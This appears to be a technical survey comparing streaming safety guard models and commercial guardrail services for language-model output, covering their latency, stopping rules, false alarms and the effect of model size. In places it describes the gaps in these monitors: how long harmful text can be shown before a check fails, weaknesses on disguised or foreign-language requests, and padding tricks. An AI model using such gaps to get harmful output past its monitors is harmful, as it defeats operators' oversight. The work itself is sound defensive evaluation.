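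It is uncertain how much recording and replaying would help HaloGuard. StreamGuard's 0.6-billion-parameter version took 4.3 milliseconds on the same type of chip, which suggests that a model of HaloGuard's size could run about five times faster. But recording and replaying made the much larger model in Chen's test only 1.26 times as fast. The same gain would bring HaloGuard to 17.6 milliseconds, or 57 tokens a second, which is still too slow to keep up with Llama 3 8B. HaloGuard also has an unusual design, in which 18 of its 24 layers use a form of attention that needs specialised software.

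They also argue that a deployed guard serves many streams at once, so the figures for 64 streams matter more than those for one. That is reasonable for estimating cost, but serving many streams at once does not shorten the user's wait.

An operator can also reduce the number of passes by sending tokens in groups. The serving example on Qwen's model card for Qwen3Guard-Stream sends eight tokens at a time, and one pass returns a score for each. This gives the guard eight times as long to finish, but the first token in each group must wait for the other seven, which takes 350 milliseconds at 50 milliseconds per token. Checking by sentence reduces the number of passes further. The guard of Yu and colleagues runs only once per sentence and takes 36 milliseconds per call.

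### Stopping rules

A guard that scores every token has hundreds of chances to stop a safe answer by mistake. If it wrongly flagged 1% of safe tokens at random and stopped at the first flag, it would cut off 98% of safe 400-token answers. Requiring four flagged tokens anywhere in the answer would reduce this to 57%, and requiring two in a row would reduce it to 4%. Real mistakes tend to cluster because neighbouring tokens share almost all their context, so requiring two in a row helps less than this suggests.

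Streaming Content Monitor stops an answer once it has flagged a set number of tokens anywhere in it. As Li and colleagues raised this limit from 1 to 10, the share of stopped answers that were harmful rose from about 84% to 98%, while the share of harmful answers caught fell from 99% to 91%. They used a limit of four in their main tests. Because the count never resets, a long safe answer is more likely to reach the limit than a short one.

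Qwen3Guard-Stream requires two flagged tokens in a row, which delays detection by one token, or 50 milliseconds at 20 tokens a second. This rule can never flag a one-token answer. Requiring a longer run would make the guard steadier, but it would miss more short answers. Ordinary benchmarks would hardly show the problem because they contain few short answers.

HaloGuard 2.0 stops an answer when two tokens in a row score above 0.70, or when a single token scores above 0.975. If four successive tokens score 0.72, 0.55, 0.74 and 0.78, it stops the answer at the fourth. The multilingual version of HaloGuard stops an answer only when three tokens in a row score 0.675 or more, so it cannot stop harmful answers of one or two tokens.

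Lenin and colleagues chose the two thresholds on the same benchmarks they used to report accuracy, which could have made the guard look better than it is. When they chose thresholds on half of each benchmark and tested on the other half, the average F1 score fell only from 83.6 to 83.3.

Whichever stopping rule a guard uses, the model has already written the tokens between the start of the harmful content and the point where the guard stops the output. For the most dangerous subjects, Lenin and colleagues recommend holding back a short stretch of text before showing it to the user.

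When the guard flags something, the software can also go back and have the model try again instead of stopping. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a test of this with CARE, which keeps a 40-token buffer and allows up to five retries. The retries added an average wait of 70 tokens, or 101 if the model reasoned before answering. At 50 milliseconds per token, that is 3.5 seconds and about 5 seconds. The Qwen Team's safety tests use almost ten times as many harmful prompts as harmless ones, so ordinary users would probably wait much less.

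### Why an early stop can mislead

Developers often report how early their guard stops harmful answers. A guard can do well on this measure without analyzing the answer, by flagging every answer to a suspicious prompt at the first token.

HaloGuard's first version seems to have reacted mostly to the prompt rather than the answer. It was tested on 332 prompts, each with a safe answer and one that turned harmful partway through. It flagged only the harmful answer for 13.9% of the prompts, both answers for 45.8%, and neither for 40.4%. It never flagged only the safe answer, which a guard that read the answers carelessly would sometimes do. When it did flag a harmful answer, it typically did so 40 tokens before the harm began. Yet its average F1 score on standard benchmarks was 72.8, higher than those of some established guards for finished text.

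The shortcut was hard to remove. In one early attempt, Lenin and colleagues trained the guard on pairs of safe and unsafe answers written by different models. It got 88% of the test pairs right, but its benchmark score rose by only 0.16 points. They suspect it had partly learned to recognise each model's writing style. They switched to pairs in which the same model wrote both answers.

The released guard is an average of the original and corrected models, which brings back some of the original's behaviour. In an earlier round, the corrected model alone caught 72.6% of harm that began mid-answer, compared with 47.6% for the average, but its benchmark score was about five points lower. An operator who mainly wants to stop answers that turn harmful partway through might prefer the corrected model.

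The Qwen Team's timing results have the same problem. In their test of 813 unsafe answers, the first flagged token fell within the first unsafe sentence 86% of the time. But 91% of these answers are unsafe from the first sentence, so stopping every answer at its first word would score higher, at 91%. By StreamGuard's measure, which also accepts stops before the unsafe sentence, it would score 100%. Such results are informative only alongside a false positive rate on safe answers, which Kavumba and colleagues report for both StreamGuard and Qwen3Guard-Stream.

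The Qwen Team's other timing test is harder to pass this way. It used 569 responses that included the model's reasoning, where harm is harder to locate. The guard detected the harm within the first 128 tokens in about 67% of cases.

Streaming Content Monitor stopped harmful answers after 18% of their tokens on average, and half of them within the first 10%. The harmful answers in Li and colleagues' data average about 416 words, so 18% is roughly 75 words. Almost all the harmful answers followed harmful prompts, but so did 6,091 of the 16,245 harmless ones. A guard that judged only the prompt, and always judged it correctly, would therefore catch 98.8% of harmful answers and wrongly flag 37.5% of harmless ones.

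The 7-billion-parameter Streaming Content Monitor caught 97.2% and wrongly flagged 2.3%, so it must use the answer, not just the prompt. Li and colleagues also trained an ordinary classifier of the same size on finished answers and then ran it on prefixes. It caught 98.4% and wrongly flagged 36.8%, almost exactly the figures for judging the prompt alone. We would expect this match if the classifier was reacting to the subject of the request, though it may be a coincidence.

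*NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared where guards stopped 300 unsafe answers with where human annotators had marked unsafe tokens. Both Qwen3Guard-Stream and Streaming Content Monitor tended to stop before the first marked token. Fang and colleagues, who were promoting a competing guard, think the two guards overreact to individual keywords. But an early stop can also be correct if the guard has predicted the harm from the preceding text, as StreamGuard is designed to do. The test cannot show which explanation is right because it included no safe answers with similar openings.

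### Delays outside the guard's own step

The published step times cover only the guard's computation. They leave out the time it takes to send each token to a guard on another machine and get the verdict back. If a product holds text until the guard clears it, a 5-millisecond round trip makes all the text appear 5 milliseconds later. It does not slow the stream, because the next token can go out before the previous verdict returns. If the product shows text immediately, the user can see harmful text for 5 milliseconds longer.

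Tokens from different users also arrive at different times. In HaloGuard's test the guard processed 64 tokens together, but in a real service a token that just misses one pass has to wait for the next. If passes run back to back, a token waits half a pass on average before its own begins. With 64 streams, that raises the average time to a verdict from 23.7 milliseconds to about 36, and the longest to about 47.

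A busy chip may slow down by more than HaloGuard's 6.7%. *Exstill* reports that a 1.7-billion-parameter model on a B300 runs at 522.9 tokens a second for one user but 342.5 for each of 12 users, so each step takes about 50% longer. HaloGuard's step was mostly fixed overhead, which hides the extra work. If better software removed that overhead, the guard would be faster but probably more sensitive to load. Kavumba and colleagues also timed their guards and generators separately, so their results do not include any slowdown from sharing a chip.

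Both tests used short conversations, with at most about 1,500 tokens for HaloGuard and 2,000 for StreamGuard. HaloGuard's step took between 22.2 and 22.8 milliseconds after 128, 512 and 1,024 answer tokens. Lenin and colleagues attribute this steady time to the 18 layers that keep a fixed-size summary instead of a growing cache. Those layers should help with long texts, but at these lengths fixed overhead would have hidden a small increase in step time in any design.

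The guard's training also covered only texts of up to 2,048 tokens. For longer answers, Lenin and colleagues score one window from the start and one from the end, so that an attacker cannot hide harmful text behind a long harmless passage. The second window has to move as the answer grows. The guard has no simple way to drop the oldest tokens from its fixed-size summary, so it may have to reread part of the text. The 22-millisecond step does not include this rereading.

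Qwen3Guard-Stream accepts only tokens from Qwen3's vocabulary. Qwen tells developers who use another model to convert its text to Qwen3 tokens and send them to the guard as they become available. This is difficult because new text can change how the preceding text divides into tokens. For example, if a model outputs "harm" and then "less", the two may form a single token, "harmless", in the guard's vocabulary. The software must either wait until more text can't change the tokens or correct the guard's cache afterwards.

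Common tokenizer software handles streamed text poorly. According to *Online Tokenization with Optimal Delay in Linear Time* (2026), two fast tokenizers, tiktoken and gigatoken, output nothing until they have processed the whole input, so a developer who uses either on a stream has to rerun it each time text arrives. StreamGuard's training method makes it easier to build a guard for each vocabulary because it attaches its targets to text instead of to particular tokens. An operator who pairs a guard with a model from a different family still has to convert the model's output into the guard's tokens, and the published step times exclude that conversion.

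## Delay when text is held back and checked in pieces

When a product shows only text that its guard has cleared, the user has to wait for the model to finish each piece of text and for the guard to check it. The reason to accept this wait is that software cannot take back what the user has already read. For this reason, *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (Frost, 2026) requires the software to decide on each piece before releasing it, so that it withholds the piece that completes a violation.

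### How SentGuard's buffer works

SentGuard, which Yu and colleagues published in June 2026, is a 4-billion-parameter guard that checks an answer at the end of each sentence. A buffer between the guarded model and the user holds the text until the guard has checked it.

1. The guarded model writes the first sentence into the buffer, where the user cannot see it.
2. When the sentence ends, the software sends it to the guard along with the user's question. The model goes straight on to the next sentence.
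3. If the guard finds the text safe, the software shows the first sentence.
4. When the next sentence ends, the guard checks the question and the whole answer so far, while the model keeps writing.
5. After the last sentence the model has nothing left to write, so the user waits for one final check.

The user is therefore always at least a sentence behind the model. If the guard flags the text, the software never shows the buffered sentence. It can then end the answer, replace the rest with a refusal, or have the model continue with only general safety information.

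SentGuard's "sentences" are often clauses, because the software ends a piece at every comma, full stop, question mark or exclamation mark. It makes no exception for abbreviations, decimal numbers, web addresses or code, so "The dose is 3.5 grams" would reach the guard first as "The dose is 3." The pieces average about 10 tokens, which keeps the wait short, but some end mid-thought, a problem sentence-level checking is supposed to avoid.

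### The simulated delay

To estimate the delay, Yu and colleagues replayed answers from their test set as if a model were writing them at speeds from 20 to 320 tokens a second. The average answer had 160 tokens in 16 pieces, and the average check took 36 milliseconds. They compared SentGuard's overlapping checks with a single check at the end and with pausing the model for each check. The table shows how much later the complete answer arrives than it would without a guard.

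| Writing speed | Time to write 10 tokens | One check at the end | Model pauses for each check | Checks overlap with writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens/s | 500 ms | 36 ms | 576 ms | 36 ms |
| 40 tokens/s | 250 ms | 36 ms | 576 ms | 36 ms |
| 80 tokens/s | 125 ms | 36 ms | 576 ms | 36 ms |
| 160 tokens/s | 62.5 ms | 36 ms | 576 ms | 36 ms |
| 320 tokens/s | 31.25 ms | 36 ms | 576 ms | 102.5 ms |

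Pausing for each check adds 16 × 36, or 576 milliseconds, at any generation speed. If the model keeps writing during the checks, only the final check adds delay at speeds up to about 278 tokens a second, where writing 10 tokens takes as long as checking them. At 320 tokens a second, writing a piece takes 31.25 milliseconds and checking it takes 36, so the delay grows by 4.75 milliseconds with each piece after the first.

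The 102.5 milliseconds corresponds to 14 such delays plus the final check. An answer in 16 pieces has 15 delays, and the formula in the paper's appendix gives a total of 107.25 milliseconds. The difference of 4.75 milliseconds is too small to matter.

A reader would not notice the slowdown at 320 tokens a second either. Kavumba and colleagues point out that when a guard is slower than the model, the text appears at roughly the guard's pace after the first release. Here that pace is 278 tokens a second, or more than 12,000 words a minute. The extra 66.5 milliseconds matter mainly to software that needs the complete answer before its next step. Pausing for each check would delay such software much more, because it would more than double the half-second the model needs to write the answer.

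The simulation seems to give every piece the average length. With the real lengths, the overlapping checks would probably have caused some delays at 160 tokens a second too. A short piece such as "However," is about two tokens, which a model writing at that speed finishes in 12.5 milliseconds, long before the guard finishes checking the previous piece. A longer piece afterwards gives the guard time to catch up, so the effect on the total delay is small. But the simulation does not measure how often a reader would see the text stall.

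The 36-millisecond figure matters more. It is the only timing in the simulation that comes from a running guard, and Yu and colleagues do not report the hardware or how many answers the guard was checking at once. SentGuard writes a verdict of "safe", "uncertain" or "unsafe", followed by evidence such as the level of risk and the category of harm, up to a limit of 64 tokens. By the memory formula for the minimum step time, a guard of this size needs at least 2.4 milliseconds per token on an H100, so it could write at most 15 tokens in 36 milliseconds. The figure therefore probably covers the verdict without the evidence.

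That figure correctly measures the user's wait, because the software can act on the verdict before the evidence arrives. But it may understate how long the guard is busy, since writing all 64 tokens would take at least 154 milliseconds. If the guard finished its evidence before starting the next check, it would begin to fall behind when the model wrote about 65 tokens a second, rather than 278. An operator can avoid this by stopping the guard after the verdict or having it write evidence only for text it flags.

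The answers in the simulation are also short. A 160-token answer is a paragraph or two, while models that reason before answering often write thousands of tokens. SentGuard was trained on examples of at most 2,048 tokens, including the question, and without a cache each check would take longer as the answer grew.

### The wait for the first sentence

The simulation measures when the answer ends but not when it begins to appear, which is the delay users notice most in a streamed answer. A model writing 40 tokens a second takes 250 milliseconds to write a 10-token sentence, and SentGuard takes another 36 milliseconds to check it, so the first text appears 286 milliseconds after the model starts writing. Without a guard, the first token would appear after 25 milliseconds.

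Adding this to the simulated delays for a 160-token answer gives a fuller comparison.

| Arrangement at 40 tokens/s | First text appears | Answer is complete |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 25 ms | 4,000 ms |
| Text held for one check at the end | 4,036 ms | 4,036 ms |
| Model pauses for each check | 286 ms | 4,576 ms |
| Checks overlap with writing | 286 ms | 4,036 ms |

Overlapping checks and a single check at the end both add 36 milliseconds to the total time, but holding the text for the single check leaves the user with an empty screen for four seconds.

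Most of the 261 milliseconds that SentGuard adds at the start is time the model spends writing the first sentence, so a faster guard would barely help. Even with an instant check, the sentence would appear after 250 milliseconds. A faster model or a shorter first piece helps much more. At 160 tokens a second, the first sentence appears after about 99 milliseconds, and an answer that opens with "Yes," shows its first word quickly because SentGuard treats the comma as the end of a piece. A guard that approves tokens one at a time, as *ADTGuard* does, avoids most of this wait because it doesn't hold back whole sentences.

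A quarter-second delay is noticeable but short compared with the time many services need to process the prompt, and it occurs only once per answer. After that, text arrives at the model's usual pace, but in bursts of about 10 tokens instead of one token at a time.

### Early stops and false alarms

When SentGuard flags an answer, the model does not have to write the rest. Yu and colleagues measured this saving on the unsafe answers in five benchmarks. The last column of the table is a rough calculation from the other two.

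| Benchmark | Share of the answer written before the flag | Average tokens saved | Tokens written before the flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 26.7% | 64 | 23 |
| Safe-RLHF | 18.7% | 90 | 21 |
| XSTest | 7.2% | 253 | 20 |
| WildGuardTest | 4.7% | 451 | 22 |
| StreamSafe | 9.0% | 164 | 16 |

SentGuard flags answers after about 20 tokens on both WildGuardTest and BeaverTails. The percentages make it look almost six times faster on WildGuardTest because the answers there are longer, so the savings depend mostly on how much the model would have written. The reported savings also exclude the tokens that the model writes during the check, which is one or two at 40 tokens a second and about 12 at 320.

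Twenty tokens is about two of SentGuard's pieces, which is rarely long enough to contain actual instructions. The guard may be reacting to the question, although it is instructed to judge only the answer. It may also have learned that the opening words usually show whether a model will comply. Either way, these savings come from answers that are unsafe almost from the start, and such answers are too rare in ordinary traffic for the savings to offset the compute a guard uses.

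False alarms also add waiting time. Averaged over the five benchmarks, SentGuard wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe answers at some point, counting "uncertain" verdicts as flags. The rate ranged from about 4.5% on WildGuardTest to 15.2% on Safe-RLHF. Stopping answers only on an "unsafe" verdict would cut off fewer safe answers but catch some harmful ones later or not at all.

If a user whose safe answer is cut off asks again and waits another four seconds, a false-positive rate of 7.41% adds an average of 0.3 seconds per safe answer, about eight times as much as the final check. Benchmarks contain many safe answers on sensitive subjects, so the rate on ordinary traffic should be much lower. Still, a more accurate guard may reduce the average wait more than a faster one.

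SentGuard's advantage over Qwen3Guard-Stream, a token-level guard, is also smaller without StreamSafe, which Yu and colleagues built to train and test SentGuard. Qwen3Guard-Stream wrongly flagged an average of 9.3% of safe answers across the same five benchmarks. With StreamSafe excluded, its average is 8.5%, compared with 8.1% for SentGuard.

Even a guard that follows an exact rule can stop too early when it checks text in pieces. Frost studied filters that look for fixed patterns of characters. One example filter blocks any text that contains both "color" and "shape" as whole words. If "color" has already appeared and a piece ends in "shape", the filter blocks the text, even though the next piece might start with "s" and make the word "shapes", which the rule allows. Waiting for the next piece would avoid the mistake but delay all the text.

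Filters like this take far less time than a language model. Frost's version saves its progress between pieces, and it checked 16,384 characters in 64-character pieces in 30.2 milliseconds. That is about 0.12 milliseconds per piece, compared with 36 milliseconds for SentGuard. Rescanning the whole text for every piece took 96.6 milliseconds. With 512-character pieces, rescanning was faster, at 12.4 milliseconds against 29.4, because it restarted only 32 times. A pattern filter can catch a card number or a banned phrase, but not the same content reworded, so a service might use one alongside a guard model but not in place of it.

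### What commercial services document

Commercial services differ more in how they release text than in how they check it. Some do not stream checked answers at all. Cloudflare's AI Gateway, which passes requests between an application and a model provider, checks text with Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter guard model. Cloudflare's *Usage considerations* puts the added delay at about 500 milliseconds per request, and more for long texts. If an application asks for a streamed answer through the gateway's own addresses, the service holds the whole answer, checks it and delivers it in one piece. If the application connects through the REST API instead, the user gets the full stream, and the service only logs the result of the check.

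In the first case, a 400-token answer at 40 tokens a second takes 10 seconds to write, and the 500 milliseconds bring the user's wait for the first word to about 10.5 seconds. In the second case, the guard does not delay the answer but gives no protection from it. In late August 2026, Cloudflare still listed streaming support as a future update. F5's *Streaming support* describes the same buffering in its security platform, which reads the provider's whole stream before running its checks.

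Amazon Bedrock checks much smaller pieces. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026), a reference page for agents built on Bedrock, gives a default interval of 50 characters, or roughly 12 tokens of English, which is close to SentGuard's average piece. A model generating 40 tokens a second writes that much in about 0.3 seconds. In Bedrock's default mode, the user waits for each piece to be written and checked. In the mode that sends text immediately, AWS sets no limit on how much the user may have read before a check fails.

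Checking text in small pieces also uses more of a customer's quota. AWS's *Best practices for applying Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to code generation workflows* describes a team of 15 developers whose coding assistants stalled because they made too many guard requests. A 5,000-character piece of code needs 100 checks at the default interval, but 5 at the 1,000-character interval AWS recommends. AWS measures use in units of 1,000 characters for each type of safeguard, and counts a shorter piece as a full unit. With three safeguards, the same code would use 300 units at the default interval and 15 at the longer one.

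The AWS example overstates the load. AWS puts it at 1,500 requests a second, or 100 checks for each of 15 developers, but that would require every assistant to write 5,000 characters a second. At 50 tokens a second, an assistant takes about 25 seconds to write that much code, so the team would make about 60 requests a second.

The longer interval also makes users wait longer if the service holds text until it has checked it. At 40 tokens a second, a 1,000-character piece keeps the user waiting more than six seconds. For code, AWS suggests skipping most checks while the code is being written and checking the finished code before the software saves it. This makes sense for a leaked password or an insecure function, which does harm once the code is in use, but it would not work for instructions that are dangerous as soon as someone reads them.

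By default, Microsoft's Azure holds text back, checks it, and releases it in pieces, but *Content streaming* does not give the size of the pieces. Customers can instead choose an asynchronous filter, which shows each token immediately and checks the text in the background. Microsoft guarantees a warning within about 1,000 characters of a violation. That is roughly 250 tokens, or more than 12 seconds of text at 20 tokens a second.

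In Microsoft's example, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and the filter for copyrighted material stops the answer after the service has already sent the 991 characters that the warning covers. The application itself then has to remove that text from the user's screen. Text that the filter flags late may also fall outside Microsoft's promise to protect customers against copyright claims.

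Under the default settings of NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, the user sees up to 200 tokens before the guard can detect a violation, which is close to Azure's limit. Operators can hold the text until it is checked instead, but at 40 tokens a second this delays the first text by five seconds plus the time for the check. NVIDIA's suggested configuration for maximum safety holds 300 tokens at a time, which would raise the five seconds to 7.5. Its low-latency example uses 50-token pieces and shows them before checking. In that example, the guard also reprocesses 20 tokens of context with each new piece, so it processes 40% more text than the model writes, compared with 25% more at the default settings.

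| Service | Default treatment of streamed text | Text per check | Possible exposure if text appears first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, gateway addresses | Held | Whole answer | Not offered |
| Cloudflare, REST API | Shown | Whole answer | Whole answer |
| Amazon Bedrock | Held | 50 characters | No stated limit |
| Azure | Held | Not stated | About 1,000 characters |
| NeMo Guardrails | Shown | 200 tokens | About 200 tokens |

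Other software can change these figures. Kong sells a gateway that collects text and sends it to Bedrock's guard, and operators set how many tokens go into each check. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy* notes that with smaller buffers the gateway rejects harmful text sooner but makes more calls. The gateway checks only prompts, not answers, unless the operator changes the default setting.

Documentation like this is good evidence of a service's default behavior and promised limits, because customers build their products around it, but it contains very few timings. NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output* reports one test of 20 requests to OpenAI's GPT-4o, in which the first token arrived after an average of 0.55 seconds with streaming and 3.68 seconds without. This test used the default mode, which shows text before checking it, so it measures the benefit of streaming rather than the delay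 from holding text back.

Cloudflare's 500 milliseconds is the most useful published figure because it describes a working service. It is about 14 times as long as SentGuard's check, although Llama Guard 3 has only twice as many parameters. Network delays, queues and different hardware could contribute, and Cloudflare's figure may include the check on the prompt. If a SentGuard-style buffer had checks this slow, a model writing 40 tokens a second would finish each 10-token piece 250 milliseconds before the guard had cleared the previous one. By Yu and colleagues' formula, a 160-token answer would take an extra 4.25 seconds, more than the four seconds needed to write it.

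An operator could avoid most of this delay without a faster guard. Using pieces of 20 tokens would leave enough time for each 500-millisecond check, but the first text would then take a second to appear. The formula also assumes that the guard runs one check at a time. Since no check depends on the result of the previous one, a service with enough capacity can run several at once. The text would then stay about half a second behind the model.

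## Small and large guards compared

A guard with a tenth of the parameters needs about a tenth of the operations, so using a smaller guard is the obvious way to reduce the compute needed for checking. The resulting loss in detection depends on the test. On ordinary English benchmarks, the 0.6-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of the same guard differ by about two points. The gap is often wider on disguised text, in other languages, or when the operator can tolerate very few false alarms. Even in these cases, training data and design sometimes matter more than size.

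### Ordinary benchmarks

Most papers summarise a guard's accuracy with an F1 score, the harmonic mean of recall (the share of harmful answers the guard flags) and precision (the share of its flags that are correct). Lenin and colleagues collected F1 scores for classifying answers on six English benchmarks and on PolyGuardPrompts, a set of 1,709 conversations in 17 languages. They took the competitors' scores from other teams' reports.

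| Guard | Parameters | English F1 | F1 in 17 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 0.6 billion | 78.8 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 4 billion | 81.0 | 75.5 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 8 billion | 80.4 | 75.8 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 0.6 billion | 81.3 | 74.2 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 4 billion | 83.6 | 78.1 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 8 billion | 83.6 | 77.6 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 20 billion | 80.9 | not comparable |
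| HaloGuard 2.0 | 0.8 billion | 83.6 | 83.1 (multilingual version) |

The largest Qwen3Guard-Stream model has 13 times as many parameters as the smallest but scores only 1.6 points higher in English, slightly below the 4-billion-parameter version. Across 17 languages the gain is 5.2 points, nearly all of it between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The change in HaloGuard's training data had a much larger effect than this increase in size. Its first version, with the same 0.8 billion parameters, scored 72.8 in English, and the second round of training added almost 11 points without adding computation at run time.

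HaloGuard's score probably overstates its performance. Choosing the thresholds on the test benchmarks added only 0.3 points, but the training data is a more serious problem. To build the corrective set, Lenin and colleagues collected the guard's errors on all six benchmarks, sorted them into types and generated new training answers for each type. They screened out copies and near-copies of the test answers, but they still trained the guard to correct the weaknesses that these particular benchmarks expose. Their test on held-out halves of the benchmarks cannot measure this effect because it varies only the thresholds.

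The average also depends heavily on one benchmark, SafeRLHF, where HaloGuard is 11 points ahead of every other guard. Without it, HaloGuard averages 84.0, while the 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3Guard-Gen and Qwen3Guard-Stream average 86.3 and 83.7. HaloGuard does worst on WildGuardTest, which includes adversarial prompts. It misses 30.1% of the harmful answers in that benchmark and wrongly flags 4.9% of the safe ones. GPT-OSS-Safeguard has the highest F1 on WildGuardTest, 80.7 against HaloGuard's 71.9. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since Qwen3Guard-Stream scores 76.3 with 0.6 billion parameters and 77.0 with 8 billion.

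Other recent small guards come close to large ones on such tests. *GLiGuard* (2026) presents a guard with 0.3 billion parameters that scored within 1.4 points of the best model compared. The larger guards that beat it had 23 to 90 times as many parameters. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard for prompts in two sizes. The version with 0.8 billion parameters averages 90.9 on seven prompt benchmarks. The version with 4 billion averages 92.1, which is 1.2 points higher, but uses five times the computation per token.

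### The same training at different sizes

Guards from different companies differ in training as well as size. Researchers can separate the effects of the two by applying the same training to base models of several sizes.

Yu and colleagues trained versions of SentGuard, their sentence-level guard, from four Qwen base models with 3, 4, 7 and 30 billion parameters. F1 on complete answers stayed between 98.6 and 98.9, and each version detected about 54% of unsafe answers within the first sentence. They conclude that SentGuard's performance comes mainly from its data and supervision, not from the choice of base model.

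This experiment is weaker evidence about size than it looks. The team ran it only on StreamSafe, their own benchmark, where scores were already near 98.7, so even a perfect guard could gain only about 1.3 points. Also, the 30-billion-parameter model is an "A3B" model, which uses about 3 billion parameters per token. The four versions therefore use roughly 3 to 7 billion parameters per token, not 3 to 30 billion.

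Yu and colleagues have better evidence that training data matters. Adding partial answers to SentGuard's training set raised the share of harmful WildGuardTest answers it detected within two sentences from 61% to 89%, with no change in the model's size. They also tested GPT-5.5, a general-purpose OpenAI model, without training it for the task. Its F1 on complete answers averaged 86.1 across five benchmarks, compared with 88.7 for SentGuard. When it checked answers sentence by sentence, it wrongly flagged about 18% of the safe ones at some point, more than twice SentGuard's rate.

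In an older Anthropic experiment, larger classifiers consistently caught more jailbreaks, meaning prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, at a fixed false positive rate. Sharma, Tong and colleagues reported the experiment in *Constitutional Classifiers* (January 2025). They trained classifiers from five sizes of model in the Claude 3 Sonnet series, keeping the amount of training data and the training settings fixed.

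Larger classifiers' detection rates also fell less on types of disguise absent from their training data, but the paper reports this only for classifiers that read prompts. The classifiers that read answers did better on these unfamiliar attacks than on familiar ones. Sharma and colleagues suggest that this is because the new disguises did not necessarily make the answers unfamiliar, and because they tended to make the guarded model write worse answers, which probably looked more suspicious. This test therefore does not show whether a larger streaming output classifier copes better with unfamiliar answers.

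The same paper also shows how much a cheaper classifier can gain from better training. Anthropic built its first prototype on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a later system on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which costs less to run. The later system had more training data, more varied disguises in that data and a longer list of permitted subjects. It let through fewer of the attacks collected against the prototype and refused about 1.7% of user traffic, compared with about 44% for the prototype. The attackers had designed those attacks for the prototype, so the comparison of attacks favours the later system, but the refusal rates on user traffic don't depend on the attackers.

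Yu and colleagues and the Anthropic team reached different results about guard size mainly because they used different tests. Anthropic used text written to defeat safeguards and held the false-alarm rate fixed. Yu and colleagues used StreamSafe, on which every version of SentGuard scored nearly perfectly.

### What an F1 score hides

Benchmark errors limit how much a better guard can improve its score. Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 cases in which an intermediate version of HaloGuard disagreed with a benchmark's label, and judged the guard to be wrong in only two-thirds of them. In the rest, the label was wrong or the benchmark's policy differed from the guard's. A larger guard with better judgement would gain nothing on those cases, and might lose points by disagreeing with wrong labels.

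Two guards with nearly the same F1 can also differ greatly in how often they flag harmless prompts. *Exstill* compares two multilingual guards with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The larger one scores only about one point higher on F1, but wrongly flags 9.8% of the harmless prompts in PHTest, compared with 20.0% for the smaller one. On a B300 chip, the larger guard takes 39.0 milliseconds to write a verdict, compared with 26.8 for the smaller one. The designers of the Exstill chip have an interest in showing that larger guards are worthwhile, because their chip makes the time difference very small. But for a product with mostly harmless traffic, halving the false alarms could easily justify the extra 12 milliseconds on a B300.

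F1 also measures a guard at only one threshold. At its released thresholds, HaloGuard wrongly flags 14.3% of the safe answers in the six English benchmarks. The rate on ordinary traffic should be much lower, but an operator who can accept only one false alarm in 1,000 safe answers may need a much stricter threshold. The guard that scores best at the usual threshold may not be the best one there.

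In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) compared LeanGuard, a guard trained for the study that has 0.4 billion parameters and gives its verdict in one pass, with guards that write out their reasoning first. LeanGuard averaged an F1 of 82.9, against 82.1 for a reasoning guard with about three times as many parameters. Under a strict limit on false positives, LeanGuard caught a far larger share of harmful cases than the reasoning guard. Reasoning guards tend to give scores close to 0 or 1, so a stricter threshold can't separate their confident mistakes from their correct flags.

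In this case the smaller guard performed better under the strict limit, so larger guards aren't always better when the false positive rate must be low. The Anthropic result is consistent with this, since all five of its classifiers had the same design. However, LeanGuard would need a lot of compute for streaming because it reads text in both directions and cannot reuse a cache.

### Disguised text and unfamiliar rules

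*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) provides the clearest recent comparison of sizes. It reports results for all three sizes of Qwen3Guard-Gen, run in the same test software on English text and on Russian text that included disguised requests. In the table, the first percentage is the share of harmful cases missed and the second is the share of harmless cases wrongly flagged.

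| Test | 0.6 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| English answers, F1 | 82 | 83 | 84 |
| Plain Russian requests | 14% / 7% | 9% / 4% | 8% / 3% |
| Disguised Russian requests | 21% / 12% | 18% / 4% | 15% / 5% |
| Russian answers | 39% / 1% | 33% / 1% | 26% / under 1% |

The three guard sizes perform almost equally well on the English answers. On disguised requests, the smallest guard misses 40% more harmful cases than the largest and raises more than twice as many false alarms. Moving from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters removes most of the extra false alarms, while misses continue to fall between 4 and 8 billion.

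Oblakov and colleagues also trained their own 0.6-billion-parameter guard on Russian text, including disguised examples. It missed 13% of the disguised requests, fewer than the largest Qwen guard, but wrongly flagged 13% of the harmless ones. The team wrote the Russian tests and used them during development, which favours their guard but shouldn't favour one size of Qwen3Guard over another.

Tests in other settings show a similar pattern, with exceptions. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) measured how guards that check the actions of AI agents performed when the language of the request changed. Every statistically significant loss of recall occurred in a guard with fewer than 10 billion parameters. In guards with 12 billion or more, the significant changes were all in false alarms. Some of the small guards also became too strict, so the paper describes this as a tendency,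 not a threshold. *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 guards on disguised material and found that none defended effectively at every stage. The versions of Qwen3Guard with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters caught none of the harmful cases in the guarded models' reasoning, which gave them an F1 score of zero.

Operators sometimes give a guard their own written rules instead of a fixed list of harms. In *AdaGuard* (2026), a guard with 0.6 billion parameters performed worse with such rules than the 4-billion and 8-billion versions, which were close to each other, and it was less consistent when the rules varied in length. *UniGuard* (2026) found only marginal differences among the same three sizes on unfamiliar rules and formats, and attributes performance more to the structure of the training data than to size. The two projects trained their guards differently, so a small guard's weakness with new rules may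 be partly due to its training.

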